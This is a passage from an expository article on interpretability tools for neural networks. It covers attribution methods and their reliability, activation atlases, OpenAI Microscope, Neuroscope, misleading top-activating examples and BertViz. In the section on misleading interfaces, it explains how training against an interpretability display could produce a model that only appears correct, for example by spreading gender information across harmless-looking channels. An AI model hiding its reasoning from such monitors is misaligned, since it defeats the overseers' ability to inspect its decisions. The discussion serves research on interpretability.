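The net evidence is the attribution to the favoured class minus the attribution to the other, apart from rounding. Several of the channels that favour the dog detect floppy ears, and pointy ears count towards the cat. The third channel has the largest attribution to "Labrador retriever" but the smallest net evidence of the six, because it also slightly supports "tiger cat". The fifth channel favours the cat mainly because its attribution to the dog is negative. Showing only the net evidence would hide these details, and showing the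 attributions to only one class would not reveal which channels separate the two.

Later research supports comparing classes. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) investigated why attributions so often highlight irrelevant features along with the important ones. They traced much of the problem to computing attributions for a single class, when the network has to choose one class over another. According to the paper's summary, they propose computing attributions for several classes and comparing the patterns. They worked with regions of the input image, so their result supports the 2018 figure's approach of comparing classes more than its specific numbers.

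The grammar can also describe interfaces that nobody had built. If training photographs become another set of atoms, a user could ask which of them most influenced how the floppy-ear detectors respond. A later Distill article, *Understanding RL Vision*, reused attribution and NMF together for a very different task, playing the video game CoinRun. The trained model's output was a prediction of its own success instead of a class, and the interface showed which objects on the screen raised or lowered it. However, the grammar doesn't show which combinations help people. The 2018 team reported no tests with users and described their interfaces as speculative.

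### How reliable the attributions are

Everything beyond displaying activations depends on the linear approximation, which can fail even in a tiny network. An example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues has one hidden neuron with activation *y* and an output that equals *y* up to a limit of 1. If *y* is 2, the output is 1 and a small change in *y* doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the attribution, although the neuron produced the whole output. The approximation can also make the attribution too large. If the output is zero until *y* reaches 1 and *y* − 1 after that, then at *y* = 1.1 the output is 0.1 but the attribution is 1.1.

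Their alternative, conductance, adds up the gradients at many steps between a blank image and the photograph, so it includes the stretch before the limit. The team compared several methods on GoogLeNet by switching off highly ranked channels one at a time and recording the fall in the predicted class's score. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with these falls, against 0.79 for conductance. The team warned that this test favours the simpler method, because switching off one channel is much like measuring a gradient. They also trained small classifiers on the channels that each method ranked highest. With five channels, the classifiers based on conductance were right about 69% of the time, and those based on activation times gradient about 57%.

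The product therefore seems adequate for estimating what would happen without a single channel, which is what a user of the Distill interface is most likely to ask. It is less good at finding the channels that characterize a class. Activation alone had a correlation of only 0.07 in the first test, which strongly supports the article's decision to separate detection from attribution. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, 2019) took a more direct approach and found important channels by altering a hidden layer's activations instead of relying on gradients.

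More fundamentally, a contribution may have no single correct value. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, *a* × *b*, and both rise from 0 to 1. If *a* rises first, the score stays at 0 until *b* rises, so *b* appears to have caused the whole increase. If *b* rises first, *a* appears to have caused it. This effect of the order is called path dependence. Activation times gradient, calculated when both activations are 1, gives each neuron a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, although the score is only 1.

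*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges the problem and suggests that an interface could display how much the attribution depends on the path. It argues that path dependence is not a concern between adjacent layers, because the relation between them is simple and essentially linear. Over longer distances, the team found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they did not think that path dependence dominated. The argument about adjacent layers covers the clicks from one layer to the next, but not the Labrador and tiger cat comparison, because further hidden layers lie between mixed4d and the output. For that comparison, the article relies on the team's experience and gives no figures.

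Two studies of saliency maps are often cited against attribution in general. The first, which the article cites, is *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017). They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, then built a second network for the same digits with every value lowered by 1. They adjusted the first layer to compensate, so both networks had identical weights and made identical predictions. Multiplying the gradient by the input still produced different maps for the two networks. More elaborate methods, which measure contributions relative to a reference image, produced matching maps with some references and different maps with others.

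This objection is serious for gradient-times-input maps over pixels, but it does not apply directly to hidden layers. The compensation makes the two networks' hidden activations identical, so the attributions computed from them are identical too. Zero is also a more natural reference for a neuron, where it means the neuron is inactive, than for a pixel, where its meaning depends on the brightness encoding.

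In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published seven months after the Distill article, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block, starting from the output. A method that explains the trained network should produce a very different map once the weights are random. Plain gradients did, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients along the way, produced almost the same map throughout.

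Gradient times input, the pixel version of the Distill method, had a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after the team randomized several blocks, because the structure of the photograph dominated the product. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately. A hidden-layer heatmap could likewise look convincing only because the activations follow the shape of the dog. The signs and sizes in the two-class comparison are more likely to reflect the trained weights than the heatmap's outline is. GradCAM, a closer relative of the Distill method, also passed. It weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them together.

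These checks are limited because their results depend on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. There is also still no set of known correct maps to compare with.

### Interfaces that mislead

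*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes that a trustworthy interface must not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model. Even an accurate number can do this. The team admitted that their own interfaces could be improved.

The opening figure shows how easily attribution and activation can be confused. A prompt on it, preserved by Koop, reads "hover for attribution maps", but the article later calls the result a heatmap of activations. Either would be plausible there, but they mean different things. A floppy-ear channel can be active over a dog's whole head but contribute to the score from only a small part of it.

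The article's last warning is about developers who use an interface to train a model. Almost all of its techniques are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how to change the network's weights to change what the interface displays. A model may discriminate in ways that its outputs do not reveal, and the team thought that people who could see its internal reasons might train it to make the right decisions for the right reasons. But this training would also favour a model that only looks right in the interface. If a developer penalized a hiring model whenever a channel for gender contributed to its decisions, the model could learn to spread the same information over channels whose pictures look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues later deliberately altered a network's pictures while barely affecting its accuracy, and training against an interface could make pictures misleading in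 the same way without anyone intending it.

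## Mapping a whole layer: activation atlases

The building-blocks interfaces describe one photograph at a time, and a program has to find new groups of neurons for each one. In March 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which presents a display that covers a whole layer at once. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal little about the words people make from them. Pictures of single neurons likewise don't show which neurons tend to be active together. An activation atlas shows these common combinations as small pictures and places similar ones near each other.

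### From a million images to one map

The program runs one million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 up to the chosen layer. From each image, it keeps the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. Each vector has around 500 numbers in the middle layers.

A projection method called UMAP then places each vector on a plane so that vectors close together in the layer tend to stay close together. The program lays a grid over the plane, averages the vectors in each cell, and optimizes an image to match each average. Images can be larger for cells with more vectors. In 2014, Karpathy had arranged photographs by their activations. The atlas instead uses optimized images, which show more directly what the layer detected.

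The program also labels each cell with a class. It computes every vector's attribution to each class by multiplying activations by gradients, as the building-blocks interfaces do, then averages over the cell and picks the class with the highest average. A vector's effect on a class depends on the rest of the photograph, so the label shows only which class the cell tends to support. In early layers the averages are tiny and the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is rarely evidence for any particular class.

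### Matching the direction of an average

To draw a cell's picture, the program needs a score for how well an image matches the cell's average. Let *v* be the average and *h* the activation vector that the image produces at one position. The usual score is the dot product *h*·*v*, but this doesn't penalize an image for also activating channels that play no part in *v*. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, raised to a power *n*:

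(*h*·*v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ.

Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *n* = 2. The vector *h* = (2, 0) points in the same direction as *v* and scores 2³/2² = 2. The vector *h* = (2, 2) adds an equal amount of a second channel. Its dot product with *v* is also 2, but its score is only 2³/8 = 1. Doubling its length to (4, 4) would raise the score to 2, so the formula penalizes irrelevant content without excluding it.

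A larger *n* penalizes differences in direction more heavily. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, used the same method with a fourth power, which would lower the score of (2, 2) to 0.5. They also set a minimum of 0.1 for the cosine term, so that an image whose activations start out pointing in a very different direction still has a score to improve. Carter and colleagues got better pictures when they also rescaled the activation space so that it was no longer stretched in some directions, but they did not fully understand why.

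### What the maps showed

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left. The images below them show fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground that blends into beaches and water. Text, people and round fruit have their own regions.

The labels add information that the pictures lack. Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion", so the network treats the sea as evidence for the animals that live in it. ImageNet has very few classes for people, and cells that show people support labels for things they use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". The team suspected that the nearly uniform skin colour in these pictures reflects the training photographs.

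Atlases of successive layers suggest how the network builds up its concepts. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people have separated. Carter (2019), announcing the work on Google's research blog, followed the cells that support "cabbage" through three layers. The pictures from the first of these layers are unspecific, those from the second could be the leaves of any plant, and those from the third show leaves curled into a ball. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar", but a cell in the later layer mixed5b shows them together. These examples fit the idea that later layers combine what earlier ones detect, but the atlases do not establish it because they do not link cells in one layer to cells in another.

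### Atlases for one class or two

To study one class, a user can fade out the cells that contribute little to it. Doing this for "fireboat" in the atlas of layer mixed4d leaves separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs other evidence, such as a background of water or buildings, to tell the two apart.

A class atlas removes the other vectors and makes a new map. One filter keeps only the vectors whose highest attribution is to the chosen class. This can exclude useful evidence. For example, fish support "snorkel", but they may support a class of fish more. A second filter therefore keeps any vector whose attribution to the chosen class is large enough, even if its attribution to another class is larger. The team preferred t-SNE, an older projection method, for these maps and suspected that it worked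 better because the data were sparser. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) later narrowed the idea to a single unit, mapping the different ways images raise or lower its activation.

In a comparison of two classes, each picture's horizontal position is its attribution to one class minus its attribution to the other. t-SNE determines only the vertical position, grouping similar pictures together. Errors in the projection therefore do not affect the left-to-right order, although they do affect the rest of an atlas.

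In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba diver's side unexpectedly included something round, shiny and metallic that also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using a locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark's side included a picture resembling a baseball. The team thought one detector was responding both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The team called such detectors "multi-use". These detectors resemble polysemantic neurons, except that the things each one responds to look alike.

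The third comparison, "frying pan" with "wok", showed noodles on the wok's side. In its announcement, OpenAI called this case particularly interesting because noodles often accompany a wok but do not make a pan a wok. The network had learned a correlation, and OpenAI pointed out that problems of fairness and bias can have the same structure.

### The patch experiment

The team tested these readings by pasting small pictures into photographs. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the top classification to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed it to "baseball".

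For each comparison, the team tried ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. In its announcement, OpenAI reported success rates of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some of the others. A patch could also change the classification, for example from grey whale to shark, just by covering part of the photograph, so the team compared each patch with a patch of random noise.

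The experiment shows that a person can read an atlas and correctly predict a strange error. It does not measure how often such predictions are right, because the team selected the comparisons, tested only one network, and reported that not every comparison reveals a patch of this kind. They also used photographs on which the network had trained. The changes in classification do not prove the explanation about shared detectors, since a baseball could affect the shark score in some other way. Changing the suspected activations directly would have tested that explanation more closely.

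Carter and colleagues compared their patches with adversarial patches, small images that a program optimizes to fool a network. They acknowledged that adversarial patches work far more reliably and that a different method would probably be better for a systematic search. Their own patches were interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the model. The atlas had also revealed the weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them, whereas an optimized patch can show that a network is easy to fool without giving a reason a person can understand.

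### Samples, averages and missing links

An atlas shows only the responses that the sampled images trigger. The team found that 100,000 images were often sufficient, which limits the computation needed but does not make the sample more representative. Because an atlas depends on its images, they also suggested making one from an unfamiliar collection to summarize what it contains.

The atlas also doesn't show how neurons combine, though those combinations were the reason for making it. A few hundred neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways, and sampling finds the combinations that occur in practice. But each picture shows only the combined result, so a user cannot see which neurons it shares with a distant picture on the map or predict what a new combination would look like. Carter and colleagues vaguely hoped that matrix factorization might help.

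Users also can't line up two atlases, because similar pictures land in unrelated places when the layer changes or the models differ slightly. The team therefore called atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. Making an atlas took between several minutes and several hours.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used atlases to compare models, looking for structure that only one of them had. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, with 20 and 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Both were right 99.0% of the time, but only the wide network's atlas had separate areas for closed 4s, looped 2s and 7s with a crossbar. The atlas showed structure that pictures of the wide network's individual neurons would have missed, because those pictures were hard to interpret. To check the finding without an atlas, the researchers kept the trained layers of networks of different widths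 fixed and retrained the last one on a new task. The wider networks did much better.

The size of the grid is another arbitrary choice, like the width of the bars in a histogram. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), and the picture shows a mixture that neither image produced. A finer grid would separate them if they are at different points on the plane, but would also give the user more pictures to read. In some examples, the team tied the grid to the zoom level, so that more detail appears as the user zooms in.

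Clustering the vectors before projecting them might avoid this problem, because the average of a genuine cluster is close to vectors that the network produces, while the average of a grid cell may not be. The team tried several clustering methods, including k-means, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages. They preferred the grid because it lets the user zoom without everything moving, and because the clusters' pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. The comparison of the pictures was a subjective judgement, and they left the question open.

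Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) objected in *TopoAct* that the projection alone can put two vectors in the same cell, in which case averaging them is an error. Their tool instead sorts the vectors into overlapping ranges by length, clusters each range in the original space, and draws a line between clusters that share members. This produces a network with branches and loops rather than a continuous map. It avoids averaging over the projection, but the user still has to choose the ranges, their overlap and the clustering settings.

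### What a flat map distorts

t-SNE converts distances into weights. For each vector *x*ᵢ, it gives every other vector *x*ⱼ the weight

exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

then divides each weight by their total. Near neighbours get most of the weight. The program sets σᵢ separately for each vector so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points around the plane until weights calculated from their positions there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points to reproduce those links. Other interfaces use such projections too, including the Language Interpretability Tool, which applies them to whole examples.

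Both methods are designed to preserve neighbourhoods, not distances. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed the consequences in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), three years before the atlases, which Johnson also worked on. When they made one cluster ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew the two at about the same size. With a perplexity of 2, it also drew dramatic clumps in 500 random points.

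Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that readers cannot infer the strength of a clustering from the map. If every squared distance grows by the same amount *C*, every weight for *x*ᵢ shrinks by the same factor, exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels in the division, so the map stays the same. For example, suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001 and 1,009. The distances now differ by only 0.4%, but t-SNE can produce an identical map. An island in a class atlas could therefore be a sharply separate group of activations or a barely distinct one.

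UMAP, which the full atlases used, has similar problems. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) found discontinuities in the maps both methods produce, which can break continuous data into false clusters. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one UMAP run appeared to split a class in two, and another run with the same default settings did not.

These faults affect one of the most appealing features of the atlases. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the map of mixed4c along which the number of fruits or the size of a crowd seemed to grow. They cautioned that they had drawn these paths on the two-dimensional map afterwards and did not know what routes the paths took through the layer's original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of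 such maps and offers a tool for seeing the distortion.

Biologists, who use these projections to map cells by gene activity, have measured the distortion most thoroughly. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. The two sets differed by more than 70% on average, where 100% means no overlap. Within selected groups, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew by a factor of 4 to 200. They concluded that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory work.

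Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed about the distances but not the conclusion. On three datasets of the same kind, a cell's neighbours on the map were often not its original neighbours, but they still predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses and checking these in the full space. If image networks behave similarly, this result is fairly encouraging for the individual grid cells of an atlas, because averaging depends more on grouping vectors of the same kind than on finding exact neighbours. It offers less support for reading meaning into the distance between two regions.

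A better projection could reduce these errors but probably not remove them. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma's *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (2025) represents neighbourhoods as networks of links and proves that almost all such networks need more dimensions as the number of points grows. Real activations are not random networks, but the result also covers typical networks with built-in clusters.

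Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. Based on earlier evaluations, they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well classes separate. Many of the papers used them for the unsuitable tasks. The advice on outliers is doubtful for t-SNE, because Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely distant and observed it placing faraway points inside clusters.

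### Atlases read by pathologists

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists see the same things in an atlas. They adapted the method to a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue, using t-SNE and grids of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells. Four pathologists independently labelled the pictures. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

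For nine types of colorectal tissue, agreement was 0.58 on the atlas, compared with 0.31 on pictures optimized for a whole class and 0.75 on real images. Agreement on the atlas reached 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer but fell to 0.11 for eleven specific types, many of which pathologists also found hard to tell apart in real images. These results suggest that an atlas can convey broad categories to a trained reader, but that its finer distinctions may be too ambiguous to use. They do not show that the pictures represent the model correctly.

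## A public page for every neuron: OpenAI Microscope and Neuroscope

An activation atlas shows what a layer's neurons produce together, but a researcher who wants to discuss one neuron needs to find it and show it to others. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the main layers of several well-known image networks. Its main contributors were Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, two of whom had worked on the atlases. They computed all the pictures in advance with Lucid, so people could open a page without programming or using a graphics processor.

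### From model to layer to unit

A user first chose a network, which the site drew as a graph of connected layers. In the example from KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020), the user opens AlexNet and selects the layer conv5_1 to see pictures of its units. Each unit, in this case a channel, had its own page. The page's address contained the network, layer and unit number, so anyone could link to it.

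Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) describes the four main displays the site offered. Feature visualizations, DeepDream images and top-activating patches of the training images were already in use elsewhere. The fourth display, synthetic tuning curves, came from neuroscience. To make one, a program draws artificial images that differ in one or two known ways, such as arcs with different angles and radii, and plots the unit's activation on each. A curve detector's activation should peak at one angle and fall on either side. Unlike the other displays, a tuning curve also shows which images fail to activate the unit.

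OpenAI had computed everything beforehand, so users could not try their own photographs the way they could with the Deep Visualization Toolbox's webcam. The pages also left out attribution, so they did not show whether a unit had affected a particular classification.

It is unclear whether Microscope launched with eight networks or nine. OpenAI's announcement gives eight in its first sentence and nine further down. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine. The difference may depend on whether two versions of the same network count as one, but this is a guess. The collection included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2, and contained millions of images.

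### Links that others can check

Anyone could already make these pictures, since the networks and Lucid were both public, but making them one neuron at a time was tedious. OpenAI wanted to cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds, and to spare other researchers the hundreds of GPU hours that visualizing networks systematically can take. It published no measurements of the time saved, but both savings are plausible because the site only has to load finished images.

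The links were meant to make research on individual neurons easier to check. A paper might describe a neuron with one well-chosen picture. To check the description without a link, a reader would first have to work out which version of the network the researchers had used, and the announcement joked that there were five versions of InceptionV1. With a link, the reader could open the neuron's page and see examples the paper had left out.

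In the announcement's example, a researcher claims that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. The part before the colon is the layer, with mixed4c shortened to 4c, and the number after it is the channel. A reader could open the three pages and see whether the optimized images and photographs showed cars, wheels and windows. If the top photographs for 4b:373 included many round objects that were not wheels, "wheel detector" would be too narrow a label.

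This would test the three labels but not the claim that one unit is built from the others, which depends on the weights between them. Olah and colleagues had examined those weights in *Zoom In* a month earlier. The car detector takes input from a small area of the layer below, with a separate weight for each position. Its weights favour wheels at the bottom and windows at the top.

As a simplified example, suppose the wheel detector has a weight of +1 in the lower half of the area and −1 in the upper half, and the window detector has the reverse. If both have an activation of 3, an upright car contributes 3 + 3 = 6 to the car detector. An upside-down car contributes −6, which leaves the car detector at zero. Two units could both respond to cars without being connected this way, and their Microscope pages would look the same. Readers had to check the weights elsewhere, such as in the diagrams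 that accompanied the Distill articles. The diagrams for the car detector also include a third contributor, a car-body detector, which the announcement's example omits.

The next layer is harder to describe with one page per neuron. According to Olah and colleagues, it has no comparable car detector, and the network instead spreads its information about cars over several units that mostly detect dogs. They considered this a case of superposition, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A Microscope user could find a page for the car detector in mixed4c, but in the next layer would find cars only as a secondary subject on the pages of dog detectors.

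### High-low frequency detectors

OpenAI credited quick browsing with helping its researchers discover high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had expected to find. These units respond to fine detail on one side of a small area and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Researchers could hardly have searched for such a unit by name, so the discovery supports looking through neurons one by one.

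Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, identified fifteen such detectors in the layer mixed3a and studied them with the same displays that Microscope offered. The optimized images all contained a contrast between high and low detail, even when the optimization favored images that differed from each other. Most of the photographs showed the edge of an object, but one unit also responded to the text of a watermark and to the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. These units therefore detect a change in detail, which often but not always marks the boundary of an object.

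To measure the tuning curves, the team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the difference in fineness. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The weights supported the same interpretation. Each detector takes input from earlier neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and from earlier neurons that respond to coarse detail on the other. Eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help detect boundaries.

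Microscope's website described its primary value as long-term comparison between models. Schubert and colleagues made one such comparison, finding similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. However, *Zoom In* had described the detectors before Microscope opened to the public. The discovery shows that quick access to neurons helped the team that built the site, but it is weaker evidence of how useful the site was to outsiders.

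### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words and pictures

In 2021 the team applied these displays to CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* credited the finding to Microscope. According to the paper's list of contributions, Petrov and Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron in the images that activated it most, and they also moved CLIP onto Microscope. The method of display clearly led to the discovery, but the public website may not have.

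The researchers used some of these neurons to predict errors that they could then produce. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". By adding such text to a picture of a dog, the team made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The trick resembles adding baseball patches to photographs of whales, but it needs only pen and paper. Other neurons revealed offensive associations. One links the Middle East with terrorism, and another responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

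With the paper, OpenAI added pages for every neuron in one version of CLIP. The paper reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. The information is presumably spread over many neurons, so it has no page of its own. Even in InceptionV1, whose curve detectors had been well studied, researchers using sparse autoencoders later found additional curve features that no single neuron represents.

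### Neuroscope

In 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope, an equivalent of Microscope for language models. It has a page for each feed-forward neuron in a range of models, including GPT-2 and small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research. Optimized inputs are awkward for text, because a program can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token entirely. Neuroscope therefore relies on examples of text that activate each neuron most strongly.

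A program ran each model over a large body of text similar to its training data and recorded, for every neuron, the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens that produced its highest activations. Depending on the model, the text came from web pages, a mixed collection called the Pile, or a combination of web pages and Python code. Each neuron's page shows its passages with the tokens shaded by activation, much as Karpathy and colleagues had coloured characters in 2015, so a reader can look for what the shaded words have in common. One neuron in a one-layer model, for instance, activates on "the" when it follows a form of "love".

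Nanda cautioned that a consistent pattern in the examples is fairly good evidence that a neuron responds to that pattern, but does not show that it responds only to that pattern. For models tested on web pages, the program processed 9 billion tokens, or about 8.8 million passages, so a neuron's page with 20 passages shows only about one in 440,000.

### When the top examples mislead

The examples can mislead even a reader who studies all of them carefully. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into vectors. They ranked sentences by how strongly they activated a single neuron, as Neuroscope does, but made a separate list for each of four datasets, which included Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books. People then looked for a pattern in the top sentences from each dataset. The sentences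 from one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another could suggest a different theme for the same neuron. The researchers called this an illusion because anyone who saw only one list would confidently mislabel the neuron.

They traced it partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences with the highest values on any one neuron are likely to be close together and therefore alike. For example, a neuron's top sentences might all be football reports in a collection of news and instructions for kneading dough in a collection of recipes. Each list looks like evidence of a specialized detector, but the neuron may only be picking out whichever group lies furthest in its direction. The datasets add to the problem because each covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

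Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for combinations of neurons, so displaying a direction instead of a neuron does not remove it. They studied the numbers in BERT's sentence vectors, and the effect may be weaker in the feed-forward neurons that Neuroscope shows. Still, Neuroscope drew the examples for each model from text like that model's training data, so readers have no second dataset to compare.

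Their remedy was to test any interpretation on several datasets. This helps if one dataset lacks something that activates the neuron. But a neuron can also respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another, and the top examples from any number of datasets may miss the second. To show both, a page needs examples from different levels of activation.

*Curve Detectors* describes one such check. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379 of mixed3b. The images came in equal numbers from successive ranges of activation. Almost all the strongest activations were on clear curves, while many images with weak activations seemed to contain no curve.

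Weak activations are far more common than strong ones. To judge how much they matter, the team weighted each activation by its size, multiplying the activation *x* by its probability *p*(*x*). Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 90 images and 500 on 10 images. The weak activations add up to 900 and the strong ones to 5,000, so a tenth of the images supply about 85% of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation. Attribution later showed that some of the rest came from faint curves Cammarata had missed.

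While labelling more than 1,500 images for the CLIP paper, Cammarata found that what a neuron responds to sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations. In many newer language models, examples also need to be separated by sign, because each neuron multiplies two numbers together. The activation is positive when both numbers are positive or both are negative, but the text behind the two cases may differ, and a single ranked list mixes them.

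Sampling more widely still does not show which part of an example the neuron responds to. Many of unit 379's strongest images were clocks, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a clock detector. The team ruled this out with attribution and its artificial curves. For text, the simplest comparable test is to write a new sentence and see whether the neuron responds. Neuroscope's stored pages did not allow this, but Neuronpedia, a later site for language models, runs the models on users' own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that it does so because top examples can be misleading.

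## Drawing attention between words: BertViz

Neuroscope covers only feed-forward neurons, not the attention heads that pass information between tokens. Jesse Vig's BertViz, released three years earlier, draws the connections these heads make. The main difficulty is the number of heads. BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single input produces 384 attention patterns. For a ten-token sentence, each pattern contains 100 weights, one from each token to every token, including itself, for a total of 38,400 weights.

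### How a head computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the calculation that BertViz displays. Each head computes three vectors for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To decide how much token *i* draws on token *j*, the head multiplies *i*'s query by *j*'s key, component by component, and adds up the products. It then converts this dot product into a weight:

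αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of components in each query and key. The exponentials and the division, together known as softmax, make the weights positive and make them add up to 1. Dividing by √*d* keeps the dot products of long vectors from growing so large that training slows down. In BERT the sum covers every token in the input, and in GPT-2 it covers only the current token and those before it.

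Suppose a token has the query (1, 2) and can attend to two tokens with the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The dot products are 2 and 4. Dividing them by √2 gives about 1.41 and 2.83, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.20 and 0.80. A plot of this head would show a faint line to the first token and a strong line to the second.

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, but the plot does not show the values. If the two values are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is about (2.0, 0.8), the first token contributes more than the second, although it has a quarter of the second's weight.

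### From one weight to every head

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, had the idea of drawing attention as lines between words. In 2017 he built a tool that overlaid several heads of a layer in different colours. The appendix to *Attention Is All You Need* contains plots of this kind. In one, several heads connect the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads appear to identify what "its" refers to.

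Jones's tool was for models with separate parts for reading and writing text, such as translation systems. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, adapted it to BERT and GPT-2 and added two more views.

The attention-head view closely follows Jones's design. It shows the text in both of two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to, with stronger lines for larger weights. The user chooses a layer and one or more heads, and can isolate the lines from a single token. One head in GPT-2 connects each word to the word before it, while another spreads its attention almost evenly over all the earlier words except the first.

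The model view shows every head at once, as a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to read word by word, but the shape of each pattern is visible, and clicking one enlarges it. This makes 384 patterns manageable, because a person can scan the grid for unusual shapes before reading any text.

The neuron view shows how an attention weight is calculated. When the user selects a token, the view shows its query, the key of every other token, the products of their components, the dot product and the final weight, with positive numbers in blue and negative ones in orange. In the example above, the products are (2, 0) for the first token and (0, 4) for the second, so a user would see that the larger weight comes entirely from the second component.

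In this view, a "neuron" is one component of a query or key vector, not a feed-forward neuron. In the smaller BERT and GPT-2 models, each head's query and key vectors have 64 components. A query component has an effect only when the head multiplies it by the matching component of a key.

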